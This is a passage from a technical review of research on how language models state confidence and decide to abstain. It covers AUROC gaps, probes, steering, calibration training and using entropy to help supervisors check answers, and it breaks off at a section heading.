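Each measure of confidence gets two scores on the same answers. One is the AUROC for predicting that the model will abstain, with low confidence counting as a prediction of abstention. The other is the AUROC for predicting that the answer is right. The decision–truth gap is the difference:

gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness).

The table gives the results on SimpleQA, using the ten-step ratings for verbal confidence. A positive gap means the measure predicts the model's later decision better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

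| Model | Verbal: correctness | Verbal: abstention | Gap | Log-probability: correctness | Log-probability: abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | +0.23 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.26 | 0.66 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 | 0.74 | 0.84 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |

Verbal confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones here, but it predicts fairly well which answers the model will withhold. Log-probability confidence predicts correctness better than verbal confidence does in every model, and it sometimes predicts withholding better than correctness and sometimes worse.

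Kumaran also varied the prompt and the rating scale and added four reasoning models. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and scale, the average gap for verbal confidence was +0.16. For log-probability confidence, the average across 23 combinations was indistinguishable from zero. The 46 results are far from independent, since they come from only eight models and often reuse the same answers, but their direction is very consistent.

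The warning in the prompt doesn't explain the gap. Without it, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but its gap for verbal confidence rose from +0.12 to +0.18.

### A perfect estimate of correctness can also have a gap

A positive gap doesn't show that verbal confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Imagine a model that rates 50 of its answers at 80% and another 50 at 40%, and is perfectly calibrated, so that 40 of the first group and 20 of the second are right. It abstains whenever its rating is below 50%. The ratings then predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. For correctness there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 40 × 30 = 1,200 of them, and the two ratings tie in 1,000, so

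AUROC(correctness) = (1,200 + ½ × 1,000) / 2,400 ≈ 0.71.

The gap is 0.29, larger than Kumaran's average, even though these ratings are as honest as possible. They predict the decision better than they predict correctness because the decision depends only on whether the rating passes a cutoff, while correctness also depends on chance.

Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. In the first, verbal confidence is a noisy estimate of the truth and the model abstains when it falls below a cutoff. In the second, it also contains a separate component that affects the decision but has nothing to do with correctness. To choose between them, Kumaran treats log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the truth, fits a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from it, and keeps only the remainder:

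remainder = verbal confidence − (a + b × log-probability confidence).

The reverse subtraction removes the part of log-probability confidence that verbal confidence can predict. These AUROCs are medians over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| What remains | Predicts abstention | Predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, without the shared part | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Log-probability confidence, without the shared part | 0.63 | 0.69 |

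The part of verbal confidence that log-probabilities don't explain helps predict what the model will do, but not whether its answer is right. Kumaran concludes that the second account is correct.

The test has a flaw, however. Under the first account, Kumaran expects the remainder to be only noise and to predict neither outcome, but this holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. Suppose the model forms one noisy estimate, v = z + ε, where z is its real evidence and ε is an error unrelated to correctness. It reports v as its rating and abstains when v is below zero. Subtracting z leaves ε, which can't predict correctness but does predict abstention, because a large negative error pushes v below zero.

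The effect can be large. If z and ε are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the chance of committing at a given error is u = Φ(ε), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Across all answers u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the calculation is the same as for the rule that uses only position in a document:

AUROC(abstention) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

A shared error could therefore more than account for the observed 0.64. This explanation is also plausible because the requests for a rating and for a decision both start with the same question, options and answer. A model that misjudges its answer when rereading it would probably make the same mistake both times. The log-probabilities come from an earlier step, before there was an answer to reread.

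The result shows that verbal confidence and the decision to stand by an answer share something that log-probability confidence doesn't capture and that doesn't help predict correctness. It can't show whether this is a willingness to commit or a mistaken belief about being right. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer before the model gives its rating could distinguish the two. A rating that expresses willingness to commit should fall, while an estimate of correctness should stay the same.

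Kumaran also points out that in several cases the remainder predicted correctness at below 0.5, so higher values went with wrong answers. The subtraction itself can cause this reversal, whereas missing evidence about the truth couldn't. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave the number 100 for nearly 99% of its answers. Subtracting a multiple of log-probability confidence from a constant reverses the ranking of the answers, and the remainder scored 0.215, almost exactly one minus the 0.79 that log-probability confidence scored. The ten-step ratings should show a milder version of this effect wherever many of them tie, so the median of 0.49 may be a little too low.

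A regression on all three confidence measures together avoids this problem and supports the same broad conclusion. A median of 2% of the variation in correctness that the measures jointly explained came from the verbal ratings alone. For abstention, a median of 34% came from the more useful of the two verbal ratings alone.

### A weaker yardstick for reasoning models

The gap was just as large in models that reason before answering. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode on four datasets, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions with free-form answers. The gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, with a median of +0.16. Some of these ratings also predicted correctness fairly well. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B's ratings predicted correctness at 0.77 and abstention at 0.96.

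Log-probability confidence works less well in these models. By the end of its reasoning, a model usually gives almost all the probability to one answer, whether or not that answer is right. To get around this, Kumaran usually cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asked for the current answer. On the hardest multiple-choice set, Gemini's log-probability confidence scored only about 0.52 at predicting correctness at that point, and 0.58 once the reasoning was complete. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability confidence in four of the seven combinations that had both measures.

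Controlling for such a weak measure leaves most of the evidence about the truth in place. Verbal confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention after Kumaran controlled for log-probability confidence and for whether the answer was right. This result is less informative than it seems, because a right-or-wrong label doesn't capture how strong the model's evidence was. The model also has its full reasoning available both when it rates its confidence and when it decides whether to abstain, so a phrase like "I'm not sure" could lower the rating and make abstention more likely.

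### The hidden state after the answer

Kumaran then trained linear probes on Gemma 4 31B, using 2,000 SimpleQA questions. The main probes read the hidden state at the token just after the model's answer, which earlier work had found to be involved in producing the confidence rating. At this point the model has received no instruction about abstaining. The table gives the best AUROC across layers, with the three confidence measures combined for comparison.

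| Source | Later decision | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the question, before the options | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Hidden state just after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| The three confidence measures combined | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Gemma 3 27B gave similar results, with 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness after the answer.

The decision probe can't just be detecting correctness. Gemma 4 abstained on 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones, so even knowing exactly which answers were wrong would predict its decisions with an AUROC of only about 0.53. Abstaining therefore raised accuracy only slightly, from 57.8% on all questions to 58.6% on the answers that Gemma 4 committed to.

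The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising than it looks, because the model determines whether it abstains but not whether it is right, and by this point its input already contains everything that could make its decision differ from one question to the next. The more informative result is that a simple probe can predict the decision before anything in the input indicates that there will be one, and more accurately than all three confidence measures combined. Verbal confidence therefore reflects only part of the internal state that predicts the decision.

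In Gemma 4, the decision and correctness probes pointed in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. This adds little evidence that the model represents the two separately, because the decision and correctness labels were almost unrelated, and probes for any two unrelated properties would probably be close to perpendicular. Gemma 3 is a slightly better test because its labels were more closely related. It abstained on 62% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, and the cosine similarity was −0.025.

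Gemma 4's answers formed two clusters along the decision direction, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% abstention rate. Kumaran takes this as a sign that the model has nearly made a yes-or-no decision by then. However, the paper describes projecting every answer onto a single set of probe weights. If the probe was trained on those same answers, its thousands of weights could separate the 2,000 answers into two groups even if the model had no such clusters.

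### What steering changed

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, March 2026) describes an earlier experiment that tested whether confidence affects abstention. The researchers gave models four-option SimpleQA questions with abstention as a fifth option. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options include Linus Pauling.

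They built a steering direction for Gemma 3 27B from questions it had answered correctly. For each question they computed a margin,

m = (confidence in the best real option) − (confidence in abstaining),

and took the difference of means between 25 high-margin questions and 25 low-margin ones. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. With the strongest steering towards low confidence it abstained on 66.5%, and with the strongest steering towards high confidence on 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between these two extremes, as it attempted more questions that it would otherwise have declined.

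Steering has a strong effect even though it changes the hidden state by at most 6% of its length. But the margin already includes the model's confidence in abstaining, so the direction may represent an inclination to abstain as much as confidence in an answer. The same problem affects the paper's analysis of how steering works. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. Since the model abstains exactly when option five has the highest probability, shifting probability away from option five is nearly the same as abstaining less.

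The later experiment avoids part of this problem by building its direction from confidence ratings that Gemma 4 gave before any mention of abstaining. This verbal-confidence direction, v, is the difference in mean hidden state between the 100 answers with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran built a second direction from log-probability confidence in the same way. The two overlapped, with cosines of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers, so Kumaran removed v's component along the log-probability direction to get v′.

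Steering along v′ towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often on 200 new questions. Steering towards high confidence reduced abstention, but by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. The part of the log-probability direction perpendicular to v also shifted abstention. So the decision to abstain responds to at least two separable directions, and one of them is specific to verbal confidence.

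The steering vector was 12% as long as the hidden state, and Kumaran compared the steered results with unsteered ones, not with results from steering in random directions by the same amount. The experiment also can't show whether v′ represents readiness to commit. If the model abstains because its estimated chance of being right is low, lowering that estimate would have the same effect.

### Whether models act on their confidence elsewhere

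If verbal confidence expresses a general disposition to stand by an answer, it should also predict other choices. The evidence for this is mixed. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. The models abstained more often when the threshold was higher, but they did not apply it strictly. GPT-4o was very cautious. When its log-probability confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

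Models do less well when they have to work out the threshold themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt sets a penalty for wrong answers, from 0 to 100, and asks the model to rate its confidence and decide whether to answer. The models mostly kept answering when the penalty was high, and they would have lost much less if they had used their own ratings to decide when to abstain. This is compatible with Kumaran's result, because a model can rank its answers consistently and still put the cutoff in the wrong place.

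*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often acted against their stated confidence in each of three kinds of action. They placed bets that contradicted it, failed to use a search tool when it was low, and defended low-confidence answers against a user while giving up high-confidence ones. Defending an answer is a direct way of standing by it, so the disposition that Kumaran measured may be specific to a private choice between giving an answer and withholding it, and may not carry over to a conversation where someone disagrees.

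### Is commit-readiness the same as sufficiency?

A model might stand by an answer because it registers that it had the information it needed, in which case commit-readiness and sufficiency would be the same signal. Kumaran's experiments can't test this, because the questions came without supporting text and nobody knows which of the facts each model had learned.

The difference in timing may not show that the decision to stand by an answer is separate from a sufficiency signal. A sufficiency signal should be present once the model has read the question and any supporting text, and in Uyar's experiment it was already clear at the end of the prompt. In Gemma 4, the decision was only weakly readable at the end of the question and became clear after the answer. But the model also read the four options between those two points, which may have given it a lot of information about whether it knew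 the answer.

The March experiment tested a point between the two, after Gemma 3 27B had read the options but before it answered. The hidden state at that point predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for verbal and log-probability confidence. At the end of the question, the corresponding AUROC was 0.62. The model and the form of the abstention choice differ from those in the Gemma 4 experiment, but the result suggests that much of the signal forms before the model has an answer to stand by. The timing therefore doesn't rule out that the signal represents sufficiency.

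Gemma 4 abstained at nearly equal rates on right and wrong answers, but in a multiple-choice test this can happen even if the decision to abstain is based entirely on missing information. About 80% of its wrong answers were the one option written to resemble the right one, so when it lacked the fact, it may often have been choosing between two candidates. If it abstained only in such cases and would have guessed right half the time, then with the same overall abstention rate it would abstain on about 13% of its right answers and 18% of its wrong ones, which is close to what it did.

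The part of verbal confidence that remains after subtracting log-probability confidence is the clearest evidence against treating verbal confidence and sufficiency as the same. Having enough information makes a right answer more likely, so a sufficiency signal should predict correctness at least a little. On the whole, this remainder did not, so it is probably not a sufficiency signal. Verbal confidence could still include one in the part it shares with log-probability confidence.

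Uyar's four contexts would directly test whether a signal reflects sufficiency or readiness to commit if the model also had to choose whether to commit to each answer. A sufficiency signal should still separate sufficient from insufficient contexts when the model commits to an answer, and a commit-readiness signal should still separate commitments from abstentions when the context is sufficient. The misleading paragraphs would be most useful because they could make a model ready to commit without the information it needs.

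## How models produce the confidence they state

A model asked how sure it is could assess its answer on the spot or draw on an assessment it had already made. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence for the second possibility. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, and a request to rate that answer on a ten-step scale.

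The two most important tokens in this prompt are the line break straight after the answer and the final colon, where the model produces its rating. A model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at the line break can't reflect the rating instructions that come later. If changing that state changes the rating, the model had begun to assess the answer before the prompt asked for a rating.

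### Confidence stored next to the answer

Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the colon had the most effect later, at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This order suggests that information moves from the line break to the colon.

Kumaran and colleagues then replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, so that the model no longer had access to its own answer. The model's confidence rating fell to the lowest step. Restoring only the line break's original state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none.

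The model's internal state at the line break might store the answer itself, which the model could assess later. Researchers tested this by copying that state from one question to another. Copying it from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the model's confidence rating, and copying it the other way raised the rating. Copying between questions with similar ratings had much less effect. A stored answer to an unrelated question would be unlikely to make the model more confident, so the state seems to carry confidence.

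They also blocked some tokens from drawing on others, using a shorter prompt that asks for a single digit.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with most effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the colon back to the question and answer | About 10%, the same as a control | – |
| From the colon back to the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| From the line break back to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

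Information about the rating therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. But blocking the second step left almost four in five ratings unchanged, so there must be other routes. With the longer prompt, blocking that step alone had no effect, probably because the information also passed through the tokens in between.

Most of these results held in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, erasing the state at the line break did not disrupt the rating, because the end of the reasoning also carried information about confidence.

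Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model computes confidence automatically while it answers, but their experiments show this only for a model rereading its answer. The prompt in the experiments began by introducing an answer the model had already given, so it must have differed from the prompt that first produced the answer.

They also argue that the stored signal is a richer evaluation than the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the state at the line break explained a further 38%. But this extra variation doesn't necessarily reflect the quality of the answer, since the average log-probability predicted correctness slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71). Some of the extra signal could be commit-readiness, which would fit the decision–truth gap that Kumaran later reported.

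### Which components raise confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its ratings too high. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then rate each answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, they made a copy of the conversation in which the true answer replaced the model's own. They compared the two using

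D = (mean raw score of high ratings) − (mean raw score of low ratings),

where the high ratings run from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30.

They kept the cases where the true answer sharply lowered D. For each connection inside the model, they multiplied the difference in its signal between the two copies by how sensitive D was to that signal. The connections with the largest products should contribute most to the high rating.

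Most of the identified components were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight of the top ten components on one dataset were also in the top ten on the other two. Removing the 3,000 strongest connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 75–79% of D.

Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements to find out what these components respond to. In the table's example, Qwen was asked for Henry Feilden's occupation and answered "architect", but he was a politician. The changes in D are averages over many questions.

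| Replacement for "architect" | Type | Change in D | Top-ten components in common with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Politician" | True answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| "Political leader" | True answer, reworded | −8.24 | 9 |
| "Priest" | Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 | 10 |
| "Board game" | Unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.68 | 7 |

Replacing a wrong answer lowered confidence by a similar amount whether the new answer was true or also wrong. If the components responded to truth, the true answer should have raised confidence and another wrong one should have changed it little. The model had chosen only the original answer, so the components support confidence in what the model said, whether or not it is true.

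This could happen even if having already given an answer doesn't make the model favour it. A model that had wrongly learned that Feilden was an architect would doubt "politician" as much as "priest". All the replacements were also presented as the model's own reply, so presenting an answer that way isn't enough to produce high confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) isolates the effect of authorship by presenting the same answer as either the model's or the user's.

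The selection of cases also limits the result. Zhao and colleagues excluded some cases in which the true answer raised confidence. When they analysed those, they found a different circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. So the truth can affect stated confidence, but through other parts of the model.

Teplica and colleagues found that a model's internal forecast of success depends on largely the same parts of the model as its answer. Zhao and colleagues found less overlap between the parts that produce stated confidence and those that retrieve the answer. Only three components ranked in the top ten for both. A model's stated confidence may therefore depend on processing that its internal forecast doesn't share.

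Steering the top ten components reduced overconfidence. In Llama 3.2 3B, it lowered the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.570 to 0.020 on one dataset. However, much of the improvement probably came from lowering every rating. Platt scaling, which only adjusts the stated numbers afterward, reached 0.008 on half of the same data.

### The forecast inside and the number outside

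Even when a model states an inaccurate confidence, its hidden state may contain a more accurate estimate. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a linear probe to predict the share that were right. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate, without solving the problem, its chances of getting it right.

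In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions and the second up to 85%. The probes' weights were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

Orthogonal weights are weak evidence that the two signals are separate, as they were for Kumaran's decision and correctness probes. Miao and Ungar's two probes also used different prompts. The cosine similarity between their difference-of-means directions from the rating prompt reached +0.26, so the signals may not be entirely separate.

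When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. The paper calls this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asked for the rating first, and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could interfere.

They then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. To build a steering direction, they gave the model 11 versions of each prompt that encouraged different levels of confidence, then compared its high and low ratings of the same question. For a new question, they used the accuracy probe to set the target confidence and a curve fitted on other questions to find the steering strength needed to reach it. The table shows the calibration error on MATH in percentage points.

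| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The steered rating is essentially the probe's forecast, output by the model. The result shows that the hidden state contains a useful forecast and that steering can make the rating match it, but not that the model can use the forecast without steering. Showing users the probe's number directly would be simpler, but the calibration results don't compare the two methods.

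### Whether the number survives rewording

A confidence rating that reflects a stable internal estimate should not depend much on how the model is asked for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass, where a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero.

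Before the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between each pair of measures. The actual correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions.

The third format asks for a decision, so it is more than a rewording. But the scoring rule implies what a consistent model should do. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

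p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2,

which is positive whenever p is above two-thirds. The models stated at least 90% in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in 26.8% of those. The number and the decision can't both have followed from the same estimate. The crowding of numbers near the top also leaves little variation for the other measures to match.

Good calibration can hide this lack of information. Ghosh and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

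Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the ratings sort answers into groups with different accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. On 842 questions, rescaled stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score. Stated confidence looked well calibrated largely because it stayed close to the average accuracy of 28%.

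Newer and larger models do much better. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Confidence stated along with the answer predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.956. Slightly rewording the request for confidence in the same answers changed the ratings by 0.04 to 0.08 on average and moved 4–9% of them across a cutoff of 0.8.

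These two models made only eight and nine errors, so the AUROCs are imprecise. Agreement was a weaker signal here, with AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.765, partly because the models repeated some mistakes. For six of the 17 errors, three further samples all gave the same wrong answer.

### Training a model to state better numbers

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to improve Gemma 3 4B's confidence ratings by training. The model gave almost every answer near-maximum confidence, and its ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.554. Linear probes on its hidden states scored 0.62 to 0.84.

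Cacioli sampled ten answers from a model for each of 2,000 trivia questions and set each question's confidence target by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target.

The preregistered plan left out questions whose most common answer was wrong, so that the model would not train on false answers. With this filter, the AUROC fell to 0.509, and the plan's decision rule was to stop. The filter had removed most of the low-confidence targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating high confidence.

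After seeing the failure, Cacioli removed the filter. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control trained on shuffled targets. But the model now rated nearly every answer either 5% or 95%. These ratings sorted right answers from wrong ones fairly well but were far too extreme. Answers rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time.

Accuracy on trivia also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Training on wrong answers is probably not the main reason, because accuracy fell just as much with the filter. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test not used in training, the AUROC reached only 0.616.

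The targets also differ from self-consistency in the usual sense because they measure how many answers are right, which requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent and still receive a target of 5%. Cacioli therefore trained the model to state something closer to P(IK), the expected share of right answers.

Other training has reduced overconfidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that the gap between Llama-3-8B's average confidence and its accuracy fell from 52 percentage points to 4.5. The training seems mainly to have changed how the later layers turn hidden states into confidence ratings.

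### Asking about the evidence

Nearly all these prompts are questions about whether an answer is or will be right. A rating of 40% could come from a model that lacks a fact or from one that has every fact but has difficulty solving the problem. Asking separately whether the evidence is sufficient could distinguish the two, but in Uyar's experiment the model's own answers to that question had an AUROC of only 0.735.

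The storage experiments also found no evidence that ratings use a judgement made before the answer. Changing Gemma's hidden state at the last token before the answer did not affect its rating, whereas Uyar's sufficiency signal was already clear by the end of the prompt. But Gemma had no supporting text, so the result might differ with retrieved passages.

How a model has to express its uncertainty also affects the confidence it states. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short stories that sometimes left a question open. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the only clue is that it isn't in the white one. The model has to say whether the pencil is in the blue one. They then strengthened 20 internal features linked to words such as "might". The table covers only stories that left the question open.

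| Form of reply | Wrongly expressed certainty | Errors corrected by strengthening the features |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, such as "is" or "might be" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| Option to say "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

When the story left the question open, the model usually indicated this with "might" or similar wording, but its ratings hardly reflected it. This may be partly due to the rating prompt, which requested the model's confidence in the answer without first having the model answer. A rating of 5 could therefore reasonably mean that the model was sure the question was open.

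Search agents can rate their confidence after gathering evidence but before answering. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected one rating after the last search and another after the answer. The first rating was better calibrated in all four versions of Qwen2.5-7B that they tested. The second rating also seemed to depend on the first. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, they replaced the hidden state at the first rating with the average from successful runs. This raised the second rating by up to 0.36 of a digit, compared with 0.07 for the same change at the end of the answer.

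Xu and colleagues scored both ratings, and later trained them, on whether the final answer was right. The first rating is therefore another prediction of whether the answer will be right, though it might seem to be a judgement of the evidence. To find out whether it also reflects sufficiency, they would need to label the retrieved passages as sufficient or insufficient and compare the ratings among wrong answers only.

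## Using the two signals to oversee a model's answers

A user who sees a low confidence rating knows that the answer may be wrong, but not whether to look for more information or check the model's work. Separate signals for sufficiency and correctness could help the user choose.

Suppose a doctor asks a model what dose of a drug to give a two-year-old. The model has the child's record and a guideline that recommends 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. The child weighs 12 kg, so the right dose is 180 mg, but the record may or may not include the weight. The table shows what the doctor should do in each case if both signals are accurate.

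| | Correctness signal high | Correctness signal low |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficiency signal high** | The record gives the weight and the model answers 180 mg. Use the answer. | The record gives the weight and the model answers 280 mg. Redo the calculation. |
| **Sufficiency signal low** | The weight is missing. The model assumes a typical 12 kg and answers 180 mg. Weigh the child. | The weight is missing. The model assumes 20 kg and answers 300 mg. Weigh the child, or give no answer. |

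A correctness signal alone would be low in both right-hand cells, so it couldn't show whether the model needs to search again for a missing weight or redo the multiplication. SuffiCE, which predicts only success, would search in both cases, even though another search can't fix a multiplication error.

In the bottom-left cell, the correctness signal could reasonably be high, because many two-year-olds weigh about 12 kg. Assuming a typical value might not matter for a trivia question, but assuming 12 kg here would give an 8 kg child one and a half times the right dose. Only the sufficiency signal shows that the answer depends on an assumption about this child's weight.

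Many of a model's wrong answers can come from contexts that contain enough information. In Uyar's test run, 368 of the 1,057 wrong answers (35%) did, and finding more text was not the remedy for those. The share will differ elsewhere because Uyar made half of the contexts insufficient. Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency label with a model's confidence, but they used the result to decide when to abstain, not to choose between searching for more text and rechecking the answer.

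### What a supervisor can learn from text

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't reliably tell grounded answers from plausible fabrications. Their first proof uses the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" in two possible worlds. The study exists in world A, but neither the study nor the researcher exists in world B. An honest model should give the study's conclusion in A and abstain in B.

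Let π(r | q) be the probability that the model gives reply r to question q, and let ε be the failure rate we are willing to accept. Honesty then requires

π(right answer | q) ≥ 1 − ε in world A, and

π(abstain | q) ≥ 1 − ε in world B.

The model receives only the question, so its probabilities are the same in both worlds and both conditions must hold at once. The two probabilities would then add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no model can be honest in both worlds.

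This result assumes that the model receives nothing except the question. In practice, a model in world A might have read the study in training or might find it through a search, and these are the two sources of sufficiency. The proof therefore shows that a model with no information about whether the study exists can't know whether to answer. It doesn't involve a supervisor. Under the same assumption, the model's hidden states would be identical in both worlds, so giving a supervisor access to them wouldn't help.

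The second proof allows the model to retrieve documents and adds a supervisor with a limited budget for checking answers. If checking a fabrication would exceed that budget, the supervisor sees the same question and reply in both worlds and gives the same reward. Training on that reply can't teach the model to give it in one world and abstain in the other. But the model might learn when to abstain from the questions the supervisor can check, and then apply this to the others. Mason and Anand verified by computer that the training updates are identical. They acknowledge that their argument from identical updates to the conclusion that the model can't learn to be honest is informal.

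If a supervisor has the retrieved documents, a text-only rater like the one Joren and colleagues built can check whether they contain enough to answer the question. The case for using internal signals is stronger when a model answers closed-book, because there are no documents to check.

### Exporting token entropies

Mason and Anand propose that providers supply the entropy of each token along with the answer:

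H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token v. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and rises as the probability spreads out.

The test used 200 questions and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half the questions had known answers, and the rest asked about things like invented people, fabricated papers and future events. Entropy separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.757. Because the labels mark whether a question has an answer, this score measures how well entropy detects answerability, not correctness.

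They then used entropy to choose which replies to check. Without checking, 75.8% of replies were acceptable, and the table gives the percentage after checking. The "at random" column is not in the paper and assumes that checking fixes every error it finds.

| Replies checked | At random | By length | By entropy | By entropy, with citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
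| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

On the same assumption, using entropy to choose which 20% of replies to check found about 45% of the errors, compared with 29% using text length. Entropy is the better guide, but text length also helps. The theorems concern worst-case guarantees, so they don't rule out text signals that are useful on average.

Made-up references had lower entropy than real ones, so high entropy would be a misleading sign of fabrication for citations. This is apparently because a model can write a plausible reference fluently without recalling any particular paper. The last column therefore adds a check of whether the cited source exists. The paper is also inconsistent about other fabrications, which one figure caption describes as high in entropy and another as low. Anyone using the method would first need to test whether fabrications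 have higher or lower entropy on their own questions.

### When stated confidence points the wrong way

Mason and Anand also asked models how confident they were. The ratings predicted accuracy with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, so wrong answers usually received higher ratings than right ones. But when Meyer and colleagues tested models on trivia, the stated confidence of the two newer models had AUROCs above 0.9.

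Newer models may simply be better at this, but the choice of questions could produce the reversal by itself. Mason and Anand included true facts that sound false, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings, and false claims that sound true, such as an invented syndrome with a convincing name. Suppose a model gives a high rating whenever its answer sounds plausible. On ordinary trivia, perhaps 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones sound plausible, which gives

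AUROC = ½ (1 + 0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70.

On questions designed to reverse those two percentages, the same rating scores 0.30. Reversing the ratings would correct them for these questions but make them misleading in the first case.

The labels may also have contributed. Mason and Anand may have scored confidence as they scored entropy, by whether the question had an answer. If so, a confident, correct reply that a syndrome does not exist would have lowered the score. They report no sample size or error bars for the confidence result, so it is better evidence that ratings can reverse than of how often this happens.

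### What a probe adds to output confidence

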